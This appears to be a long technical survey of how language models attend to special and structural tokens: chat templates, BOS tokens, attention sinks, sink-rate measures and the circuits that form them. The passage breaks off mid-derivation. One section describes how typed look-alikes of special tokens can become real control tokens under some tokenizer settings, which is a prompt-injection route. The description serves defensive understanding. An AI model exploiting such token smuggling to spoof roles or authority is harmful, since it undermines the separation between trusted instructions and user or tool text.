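# How language models attend to special and structural tokens

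## Special tokens, attention and what a marker could be for

A large language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers reserve some of these numbers for special tokens, which mark structure and don't represent any text. Software inserts them to show where an input begins, where a message ends or who wrote it. Ordinary tokens can also mark structure (a newline, a full stop, a label such as "Answer:"), and the term *structural token* covers both kinds.

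Structural tokens have little meaning of their own, yet many models give them a lot of attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another. The first token often receives more attention than any word in the text. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that draws attention from many parts of the model regardless of the text's content, and they disagree about what that attention does. A structural token might mark how the model should treat the surrounding text, hold information about earlier text, give the model one more position to compute at, or only absorb attention that would not be useful elsewhere. The evidence comes mostly from models with public weights, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia, because most of the experiments require access to the network's internals.

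### One question before and after the template

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. Take a list with a single message, whose role is "user" and whose content is "What is the capital of France?". According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the software library that many researchers use to run open models, a chat model does what every language model of this type does: it continues a sequence of tokens. So the software has to turn the list into one sequence first, and the chat template is the fixed pattern for doing it. Under the format in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, the message becomes this:

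| Place | What stands there | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token | special token |
| 2 | header-opening token | special token |
| 3 | the word "user" | role token, an ordinary word |
| 4 | header-closing token | special token |
| 5 | a blank line | newlines, ordinary but structural |
| 6 | What is the capital of France? | text, several tokens |
| 7 | end-of-turn token | special token |
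| 8 | header-opening token | special token |
| 9 | the word "assistant" | role token, an ordinary word |
| 10 | header-closing token | special token |
| 11 | a blank line | newlines, ordinary but structural |

Only the sixth row comes from the user. Each role name is a plain English word, and the pair of special tokens around it marks it as a header. The blank lines are also part of the format. Meta's *model cards and prompt formats* tells developers that any newlines in the pattern must reach the tokenizer, the program that converts text into token numbers.

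The last four rows open the assistant's message and leave it empty. Hugging Face warns that without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final newline position. When the answer is complete, the model produces its own end-of-turn token, which signals the surrounding software to stop.

Other model families mark the same structure differently. Alibaba's Qwen models put one special token before the role name and another after the message. Microsoft's Phi-3 uses a single special token for the whole assistant marker. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that were fine-tuned from the same Mistral base model but use different markers, and expects either to perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. This variety is useful for experiments. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that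 wraps identical text in different role markers, points out that an effect that persists across such varied markers cannot be an artifact of one template.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, note that Llama and Mistral models begin every sequence with a BOS token, while Qwen and Pythia do not. According to Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core Concepts"), Qwen's developers pack several documents into one training sequence and put an end-of-document token after each, but no fixed token at the start. A Qwen chat prompt therefore opens with the token that begins a turn. Since the first token is not always a BOS token, a good part of the research on sinks is about which of the two matters.

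Software sometimes inserts the BOS token twice. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) found this mistake in the code of an earlier tool that measures attention. The code converted the templated prompt to a string that already included the BOS token, then passed it to a tokenizer that added another by default. This shifted every later token by one position, so the code measured attention over the wrong stretches of text. A similar mistake could well change the results of a study of what the first token does, and it would be hard to detect from those results.

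Special tokens also have to acquire their functions, and chat markers may do so late. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving chat tokens random vectors before pre-training. These vectors stayed unchanged until a later stage, called mid-training, when conversations in chat format first appeared. This worked in the smaller model, but in the larger one the mismatch between these vectors and those of ordinary tokens made training unstable. The developers then initialized each marker with the average of the vectors for the word pieces in its name and added a warm-up of 100 steps. A BOS token that precedes all text from the start of pre-training has a very different training history, and there is no strong reason to expect it to do the same job as a chat marker.

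### Real markers and typed look-alikes

In principle, nothing special happens if a user types the characters that developers use to write a special token, because the real token is a number and the typed characters are text. In practice, this depends on the order in which the software processes the input.

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes how the company separated its markers from user text. In its first format, the markers around a user's instruction were plain strings. The tokenizer could split each one into about three ordinary tokens, and users could type them. Later tokenizers gave the markers numbers that no string maps to. The software now encodes the user's message separately and then places the markers' numbers on either side, so if a user types a marker, it stays in the message as ordinary text.

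Unlike Mistral AI's software, Hugging Face's library turns the list of messages into one long string before converting it to numbers, as Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* points out. In that string, a marker from the template and a marker that a user typed consist of the same characters, and by default the tokenizer converts both into the special token. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation lists an option that splits them into ordinary pieces instead. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports that Phi-3's assistant marker becomes the single token 32001 by default and six ordinary tokens with the option on. If the software applied this option to a finished prompt, it would also split the template's own markers, so it has to encode the user's text separately. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same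 Bytes, Different Authority*, found that the option leaves markers for tool output whole in 33 of the 67 tokenizer configurations they examined.

Qwen's developers originally treated special tokens appearing in input as ordinary text by default, which is safer, but later changed this. Qwen's *Tokenization* gives the example of a line of code that prints the characters of the end-of-document marker. Treated as text, the line becomes eight ordinary tokens. If the marker is parsed as a special token, the line becomes four tokens, including the real end-of-document token. The developers call the first treatment correct, but they switched because it conflicted with "(albeit unsafe) practice in the community".

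Special tokens are usually defined as entries that ordinary text cannot produce. That is the intention, but careless software can let ordinary text produce them. Researchers can use look-alikes, which spell out a special token in ordinary tokens, to keep every character of a prompt fixed while changing whether the model receives the reserved token. This separates the effect of the token from the effect of its spelling.

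### How attention moves information

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The model keeps one vector per position, and every layer adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is the hidden state. Each layer has two parts that add to the residual stream. The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. The attention heads, often dozens per layer, are the only components of a standard transformer that move information between positions.

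A head computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state. The query at position $i$, written $q_i$, encodes what the head searches for on behalf of that position. The key $k_j$ encodes what position $j$ has to match it, and the value $v_j$ is what position $j$ will contribute if it matches. The head scores each pair by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, and the softmax function turns scores into weights:

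$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ attends to position $j$. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. The head multiplies $o_i$ by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

A head's attention weights at any position must sum to one, because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. Suppose a head at the third position has scores of 4 for the BOS token, 1 for the next word and 0 for the word at its own position, giving weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If all three scores were equal, whether at zero or minus one hundred, each token would get a weight of one third, since only the differences between scores affect the weights. A head therefore cannot avoid contributing by giving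 every token a low score. It can contribute almost nothing by concentrating its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. If the BOS token in the example has such a value vector, the output is about 0.047 of one word's value vector plus 0.017 of the other's, which is very small.

The limit $m \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so each position may attend only to itself and to earlier ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its sum has a single term, whose weight is one whatever the score. Peng and colleagues base their account of sinks on the fact that a head mixes several values together at every position except the first.

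At every layer, the hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token. If that token is always the BOS token, the state is the same in every prompt, so it cannot contain a summary of the question that follows. An end-of-turn token comes after the message and can attend to all of it, so its hidden state could in principle contain any information from the message.

### Four things a marker could do

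The token serves as a **resting place** for attention when a head has nothing to add. It needs a key that attracts queries and a value that has little effect on the head's output. Its content doesn't matter, and a state that never varies would work well. Some researchers call this a no-op, a computing term for an instruction that does nothing.

A special token could act as a **summary store**. Its hidden state collects information from earlier text, and later tokens get that information from it instead of from the original words.

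A marker could give the model extra computation. The token has no content, but every layer still processes it, and the model can use that processing to compute a result. Later positions can then access the result through attention.

A marker could be a **control signal**, a token that changes how the model treats other text. For example, a role token could make the model follow an instruction from a user but treat the same sentence in a tool's output only as information. Whether role tokens actually have this effect is a separate question.

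People often describe what these tokens offer as "scratch space", which can mean any of the first three: a place to put surplus attention, a store of notes for later, or room for working. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A resting place for attention is nearly the opposite of a summary store, because it has to contribute almost nothing, while a summary store has to contribute something specific.

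*BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, cites work that treats the attention sink as an implicit no-op and more recent work in which the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the output. In a causal text model, a BOS token in first place cannot encode or compute anything that depends on the prompt, because the mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. It might still encode something constant, roughly what to expect of text in general. A sink further along, on a newline or a separator, can draw on earlier text, so whether it encodes global information about the prompt remains open.

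The same marker can serve more than one of these functions. A model has hundreds of attention heads or more, and one head could attend to a newline by default while another retrieves a fact from it.

### What each account predicts

Ablation means removing or disabling a part of the model or its input to see what changes. Applied to a structural token it can take several forms. An experimenter can delete the token from the sequence, or leave it in and overwrite its hidden state with a constant. A change to the mask can hide the token from later positions while leaving its own processing alone. A swap replaces it with another marker and keeps all the text the same. The four accounts lead to different expectations:

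| If the token is a ... | Delete it | Hold its state constant | Hide it from later tokens | Swap it for another marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resting place | broad damage, unless another token takes over as sink | little change | as for deletion | little change, if the new marker attracts heads too |
| summary store | loss of particular facts from earlier text | the same loss | the same loss | little change, if the new marker also collects |
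| place for extra computation | worse results on hard tasks, little change on easy ones | the same | the same | little change |
| control signal | nearby text treated as if from an unclear or wrong source | depends on the constant | loss of the signal, unless the message has already absorbed it | behavior moves toward what the new marker calls for |

Deletion is the easiest of these to carry out but probably the hardest to interpret. It removes all of the token's effects at once, shifts the tokens after it, and leaves the model with a format that may never have appeared in its training. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing the BOS token greatly reduces performance in a model that always had one during training. Any of the accounts could explain such a drop, but so could the unfamiliar format alone.

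Overwriting a marker with a constant is the better way to tell whether it is a resting place for attention or a store of information, but the result depends heavily on the constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares the usual choices. Zero is simple, but it is an arbitrary point and can push the model far outside its normal range. At a sink, it would also wipe out the key that attracted the heads. An average over many prompts removes only the information that varies between them. It is the right choice here because it should erase a stored summary but leave a resting place working.

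However, the state of a role token that means "user" may be nearly the same in every prompt, so averaging it over user messages would preserve any control signal it carries. A researcher who saw no effect might then conclude that the token did nothing. To erase the distinction between roles, the average would have to include several of them. Swapping markers avoids this problem. It also tests the control account's most distinctive prediction, since none of the other accounts predicts a change toward what the new marker calls for.

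None of the four interventions distinguishes well between a marker that stores a summary and one that provides extra computation, since in both cases later tokens depend on a state that varies with the prompt. Checking whether the state contains something already present in the earlier text or a result the model had to derive would help. So would testing whether adding more blank tokens improves performance on difficult problems, as it should if the model is short of room to compute and has learned to use them.

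The model predicts the first word of the answer at the last structural token of the prompt, which is the blank line after "assistant" in the example above. Hiding this token from later tokens therefore doesn't change that first prediction, whatever the token's function.

Researchers also use activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations in one run of a model with saved activations from a run on a different input, then observing the output. For example, one could run the question about France and a matching question about Japan, copy the hidden state of the end-of-turn token from the first run into the second, and see whether the model now answers "Paris". If it does, that token's hidden state carried the country or something derived from it. Other studies copy states from one model into another.

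Papers disagree about how much activation patching proves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it can establish definitive causal claims. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Heimersheim and Nanda advise treating a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up, not as a full explanation of the model's algorithm. This more cautious view looks right for chat templates, where markers come in clusters. If the end-of-turn token and the header tokens after it all carry the same fact, patching any one of them may do nothing, because the model can still get the fact from the others. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives some idea of how much single patches can miss. In 171 of its 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the predicted interaction between two sites was over ten times more visible (in mean square)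 when the experimenters patched both at once.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a message came from the user or from a tool. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it, and it may not have come from a role marker. Users and tools write differently, so a probe could learn to tell them apart by style alone unless the experimenter gives both roles the same text.

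## What attention maps show and what they leave out

An attention map lists the weights $a_{ij}$ of one head on one text. The model computes these weights anyway, so they are the easiest evidence about structural tokens to collect, and the dispute over those tokens largely began with attention weights.

### BERT and its separator token

BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in hidden words instead of writing text. It has no causal mask, so each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its input starts with a classification token (CLS) and has a separator token (SEP) after each passage.

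In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the base version of BERT on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to SEP. Since SEP occurs twice in a segment, evenly spread attention would give it about 1/64 of the total. Attention favored CLS in the early layers, SEP in the middle layers, and full stops and commas in the deep layers.

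Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP works as a no-op, because they found heads that attended to SEP when their usual pattern did not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to SEP. The researchers doubted that SEP stores a summary of its paragraph. A token that collects information should attend broadly over the paragraph, but at SEP positions the heads put more than 90% of their attention on the two SEP tokens.

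In BERT's last layer, attention from CLS has an entropy of 3.89 nats, about as broad as an even spread over 49 tokens. This fits the token's training task of predicting whether the second paragraph really follows the first. So even within BERT, special tokens may play different roles, with CLS gathering information and another token receiving attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere.

Clark and colleagues then checked how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes high, these gradients become very small for SEP. The formula for a head's output gives a reason to expect this:

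$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. This supports the no-op reading, but only for small changes. Moving half of a head's attention off SEP would be a large change, because the weight would have to go to words whose values may matter a lot.

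### The sink rate

Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to inspect one by one. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the measure that most later studies use. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they average the attention that position $k$ receives from itself and every later position in a text of $T$ tokens. The sink rate is the share of all heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

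$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Gu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 and the length at 64 tokens. They concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

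The measured sink rate for the first token was 99% in Llama 3-8B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. On random tokens the rates were still 91%, 75% and 70%, so the sink does not depend on meaningful text. When the input was a single repeated token, the rate fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. All positions then have the same hidden state and share the attention.

The measure depends heavily on text length. Suppose a head always gives the first token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. Its average attention to the first token is 0.83 over a text of 64 tokens and 0.20 over one of 2,048. The head counts as having a sink only in the short text, although it assigns the same scores in both. Sink rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when measured on texts of the same length.

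A threshold also hides differences in strength. Khalil's *The Singular Anchor* compared attention to the first token with attention to the next few in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on five kinds of text. In every family, the first token received more attention by over six standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Its share of attention was highest for short texts and lowest for code, but Gu and colleagues found that the kind of text hardly affects the sink rate. These results can both be right, since a head whose average attention to the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.5 still counts as having a sink.

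Averaging over layers can also mislead. When Peng and colleagues deleted the BOS token from Llama 3.1-8B, the sink rate at the first position fell from 93.7% to 89.4%. The drop came entirely from the first two layers, and from the third layer on, the rate was about 95% with or without the token. In Mistral-7B, the same deletion lowered the rate from 87.5% to 1.9%.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another definition, in which the total attention a sink receives must be, for example, 1,000 times the average token's total. The attention weights from each position sum to one, so the average token also receives a total of one. At that threshold, no token can qualify in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

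The survey includes low information content in its definition of a sink, so the definition already assumes the resting-place account. A token that drew heavy attention and also stored a summary would not be a sink by this definition, even if its attention map looked similar.

### Sinks across model families

Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, a study of which tokens a model can drop from memory, measured eleven models on texts of 2,048 tokens with a threshold of 0.3. Seven of them show the range:

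| Model | Change to standard attention | Reach of the layers | Sink rate, first token | Mean attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | none | full | 80% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | full | 39% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | normalized queries and keys | full | 55% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | capped scores | alternating, window of 4,096 | 54% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 4B | normalized queries and keys | alternating, window of 1,024 | 27% | 20% |
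| Qwen3.5-9B | gated output | linear and full layers | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | learned sink | window of 128 in half the layers | 3% | 3% |

Park and colleagues associate the newer designs with weaker sinks. The last two rows fit this well, but the middle rows are less clear. Qwen2.5-7B lacks the newer mechanism but has a lower sink rate than Qwen3-4B, which has it. Its rate also varies sharply from one layer to the next.

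One of two causes of the low figure for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, is that half of its layers use a sliding window, in which a position can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, only 128 positions can attend to the first token, so the average attention it receives in these layers cannot exceed 6.25%. By Gu and colleagues' formula, none of these heads could reach the threshold, whatever they had learned. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) similarly note that once the first token leaves GPT-OSS's window, the architecture forces attention to it to be zero, so the zero is not evidence that a sink-like state has gone.

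The other cause is the learned sink. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the formula for the version it took over from recent open models. Each head has one extra number $s_h$ in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(s_h) + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

This works like an imaginary token that receives attention but adds nothing to the output, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. A low sink rate in such a model is compatible with the resting-place account, because the heads can put attention on the imaginary token instead of a real one.

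Qwen3.5 multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between zero and one, which lets the model reduce that output directly. Qiu and colleagues (2025) used such a gate to cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026).

Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, and most of its layers are linear. Linear layers keep a running state instead of weighing every earlier token, so they produce no distribution over positions and their sink rate is undefined. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a plan for testing the hybrid model Kimi K3, warns that such a model can appear to have little sink attention because the average excludes three quarters of its layers. It commits to publishing the figure for each layer. Park and colleagues' layer-by-layer plots suggest that this does not explain Qwen3.5's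 low sink rate, since its rates are near zero throughout.

Sinks are less consistent in Qwen3.6-27B, a related hybrid with full attention in 16 of its 64 layers. They vary with layer and text length, so no single number describes the model well. Yang and Song tested it and recorded a sink whenever at least half of a layer's heads gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention on average. With 256-token texts, 11 of 50 prompts showed a sink at layer 15, none at the next full-attention layer, 11 at layer 47 and none at the full-attention layer after that. With 64-token texts, 45 of the 50 prompts showed a sink in at least one layer, compared with 27 at 256 tokens.

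Sliding-window layers also show that sink attention can move. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports tests in which Gemma 4 models received a text, an image and a question. When the image took up about 1,100 tokens, the opening text was outside the window, and the image received 51% to 60% of the question's attention in these layers. With a coarser version of the image, about 280 tokens long, the opening text was inside the window and received 37% to 49%, while the image's share fell to between 14% and 19%. Much of the attention to the longer image had evidently gone there because the opening text was out of reach.

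First-token dominance also appears outside ordinary attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapted the sink rate to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries a running state through the text and has no softmax attention. The study computed equivalent weights from the model's internal operations and found that the first token dominated, increasingly so in deeper layers. These reconstructed weights can't be compared with Llama's attention weights, but softmax may not be the only cause of first-token dominance.

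### Separators and chat markers

There are many measurements of the first token but few of role tokens, end-of-turn tokens and other chat markers, and most of those few are indirect.

Gu and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions and found similar sink rates: 99.0% and 98.9% for Llama 3-8B, and 97.5% and 88.3% for Mistral-7B. But these figures cover only the first position, not markers later in the sequence.

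The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on hidden backdoors, plots the share of attention each token receives in individual heads. Delimiters and placeholder tokens from the chat template had large peaks, much higher than the attention to the label "ASSISTANT:", which takes up five tokens. This is direct evidence that template tokens can receive more attention than a role label. However, it comes from selected heads, and because the label was plain text, the result may not hold for templates that put the role name between special tokens.

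Many studies use template tokens only to divide a prompt into segments. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a typical example, uses them to split the conversation into system, user, reasoning, tool-call and observation segments. It adds up the attention to each segment but gives no separate figures for the template tokens.

There is somewhat more evidence on ordinary separators. *LayerCake* (2025) measured attention from the first answer token on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Punctuation received more attention than other kinds of token in layers 0 to 4. However, the study counted the BOS token as punctuation, and a strong attention sink on that token could produce the result by itself. *Think in Sentences* (2026) added a special delimiter between sentences in school mathematics problems. The last token of each sentence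 attended substantially more to this delimiter than to natural punctuation such as full stops and newlines.

A separator can also change how much attention a model gives to other tokens. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-instruct had to look up an entry in a small dictionary. Separating the examples with newlines instead of spaces raised attention to the correct key by 25%. A map of attention to separators would not show this increase.

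The most detailed figures for chat-template tokens come from an image generator. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied a model that receives its prompt inside a chat template. Five template tokens took 76% of the attention from image to text, or 6.4 times as much per token as the content words. In one head they took 99.8% of all attention. The study concludes from causal tests that these tokens carry the meaning of the prompt, although they look like a classic attention sink on a map. They come after the content, so a text encoder can write that meaning into them. A chat model may work differently, but this case shows that tokens that store a summary can have nearly the same attention map as tokens that only absorb spare attention.

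### Why a weight is not an effect

Some memory-saving methods, such as H2O and SnapKV, keep the tokens that have received the most attention. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), these methods rely on the implicit assumption that attention tracks causal importance. A small calculation shows how this assumption can fail.

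Suppose a head chooses among 100 keys, of which one scores 5 and the other 99 score 0. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the high-scoring token gets

$$\frac{148.4}{148.4 + 99} \approx 0.60$$

of the weight, and each of the others gets about 0.004. Write $v_s$ for the value vector of the high-scoring token and $\bar v$ for the average of the other 99. The head's output is then

$$o \approx 0.60\, v_s + 0.40\, \bar v$$

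Let the value vectors have just two components, with $\bar v = (0, 1)$:

| Value of the high-scoring token | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| (3, 0) | (1.8, 0.4) |

The attention map is identical in both rows. In the first row, the token with 60% of the attention adds nothing to the output and only shrinks what the other tokens contribute, while in the second row it dominates the output.

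A token can have a nonzero value vector without carrying information about the text. For example, a BOS token at the start of a prompt has the same value vector in every prompt, so a head that attends to it would just add a constant.

Even if the sink's value vector is zero, this head still adds 40% of an average over the text. Its output comes close to zero only if the sink's score is higher. At a score of 10, the other tokens share less than half a percent of the weight. A strong match with another token can also draw weight away from the sink. If one of the 99 words scored 7 instead of 0, it would take 82% of the weight and leave the sink with 11%. A head could therefore link objects to verbs where there are any and attend mostly to a separator otherwise.

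Actual sinks seem to resemble the first row of the table. In Llama 3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has much shorter value vectors than other tokens, although its hidden state is much larger. Its keys are also short, but they attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

### Vector norms and effective attention

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures how much each token contributes to an attention head's output in BERT. It defines $f(x_j)$ as the vector that token $j$ would add to the output if its attention weight were 1, after multiplication by the value matrix and the head's output matrix. The token's contribution is measured by the length $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, whereas an attention map shows only the weight $a_{ij}$.

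On 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had used, CLS, SEP and punctuation again received very large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. For SEP, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was high. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

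This strongly supports the no-op reading of SEP. However, BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, although its attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency, so the short vectors for SEP and the full stop may partly reflect how often these tokens occur. A vector's length is also an imperfect measure of its effect, since long vectors can cancel each other out and later layers may be sensitive to a short one.

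A different method removes the part of the attention pattern that cannot affect a head's output. Brunner and colleagues (2020) had split the matrix of attention weights $A$ into two parts, $A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}$, such that the first gives zero when multiplied by the matrix of value vectors $V$:

$$AV = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})V = A^{\perp}V$$

The remaining part, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. The split removes some attention whenever the text has more tokens than the value vectors have components, because some weighted combinations of the value vectors must then sum to zero. If a single token's value vector is zero, the split removes all the attention to that token.

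Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, computed effective attention for BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks. A classifier sorted the attention maps by shape, including vertical stripes, which mostly appear when many words attend to the same delimiter. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the share of purely vertical maps fell from 27.9% with raw attention to 11.5% with effective attention. Attention to SEP no longer dominated the final layer on four of the five tasks, and attention to punctuation also fell. Attention to CLS stayed about the same.

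Effective attention weights can be negative or larger than one, so they can't be interpreted as shares of attention. The method can also move weight between tokens. If two tokens have identical value vectors, it splits their combined weight equally, even if the head attended to only one. This doesn't change the head's output, but the weights no longer show which token the head attended to.

The two methods give similar results for SEP and punctuation but different results for CLS, whose contribution Kobayashi and colleagues found to be small. Sun and Marasović note the conflict but don't resolve it. Part of the reason may be that they used fine-tuned models, while Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for classification trains the model to put its answer in the CLS position, which encourages it to store information there but not at SEP.

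## How the network turns the first position into a sink

When every text begins with a BOS token, an attention map cannot show whether the heads respond to that token or to its position. Researchers have tested this by putting other tokens in the first position and moving the BOS token elsewhere.

### The BOS token or the first position

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tried every vocabulary entry of seven Llama and Qwen models as the first token. They checked for massive activations, hidden-state values far larger than the rest, which usually appear at sink tokens. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of the 128,256 entries produced them in first position, and the share was at least 98.4% in every model. Most of the entries that didn't were rare characters whose vectors had probably changed little during training. The entries that produced massive activations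 in first position rarely did so later in a text.

Deleting the BOS token gives a similar result for Llama. When Peng and colleagues did this, the sink weakened only in the first two layers of Llama 3.1-8B but nearly vanished in Mistral-7B. In Llama 3.2-1B, the overall sink rate dropped from 90.32% to 79.49%, with almost all of the loss in the first two layers.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, kept the BOS token but swapped it with the 16th token of each text. They measured sink rates on 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens:

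| Model | First position, before the swap | First position, after | 16th position (BOS), after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

Before the swap, the rate at the 16th position was practically zero. The Llama models therefore have two ways to form a sink, one that depends on the BOS token and one that works for whatever token comes first. Mistral relies mainly on the BOS token.

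Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention. They argue that during Mistral's training the first token soon dropped out of reach of later positions, so the model never developed a sink tied to the first position. They did not test this explanation, and it seems incomplete because the BOS token drops out of reach at the same point as the first position, yet Mistral learned to use it as a sink.

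A BOS token also affects how quickly a sink forms. Peng and colleagues trained models of about one billion parameters with and without one. After 20 billion tokens of training, the sink rate was 36.3% with a BOS token and 10.3% without. After 100 billion, the rates were 76.6% with it and 79.9% without, and the two models did about equally well on benchmarks.

One proposed explanation is that, during training, the first position has to predict the next token while also becoming a sink. After a BOS token, the best prediction is always how often each token begins a text. Without a BOS token, the best prediction depends on which token came first, so it is harder to learn and interferes with the sink for longer.

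### An output that other tokens have not diluted

Peng and colleagues call the mechanism that depends on position the P0-Sink Circuit, after "position zero", their name for the first position. In Llama 3.1-8B it takes two layers:

1. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value vector.
2. At later positions, each head outputs an average of several value vectors, whose differences partly cancel out.
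3. The MLPs in the first two layers respond to this contrast. They add a very large vector to the first position's hidden state, in almost the same direction whatever the token is.
4. In later layers, many heads have queries that match this direction, so they attend to the first position.

A simple model shows how much averaging shrinks a head's output. Peng and colleagues assume that every value vector has length one and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to a common direction $u$, so that the vectors form a cone:

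$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, s_i$$

Each $s_i$ is a random vector of length one, perpendicular to $u$ and independent of the others. If a head gives these tokens the weights $p_i$, its output is $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$. The shared part along $u$ survives the averaging because the weights sum to one. The random parts partly cancel, which gives an expected squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]$$

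At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the length is 1. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and a later position spreads its attention equally over 16 tokens, the sum of squared weights is 1/16, so the expected squared length is $0.36 + 0.64/16 = 0.40$ and the length is about 0.63.

The measured lengths follow this pattern but fall more slowly. In Llama 3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first attention layer's output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.63 at the 17th, which is 72% of the length at the first. An exact match would be surprising, since 0.6 is only an example and real heads don't spread their attention equally.

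Length alone can hardly be what identifies the first position. In Llama 3.2-1B the output had a length of 1.04 at the first position and 1.03 at the second, a difference of about 1%. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, provide better evidence about the signal. They took the attention output $o$ of a token in the middle of a text and stretched its difference from the average value vector $\mu$:

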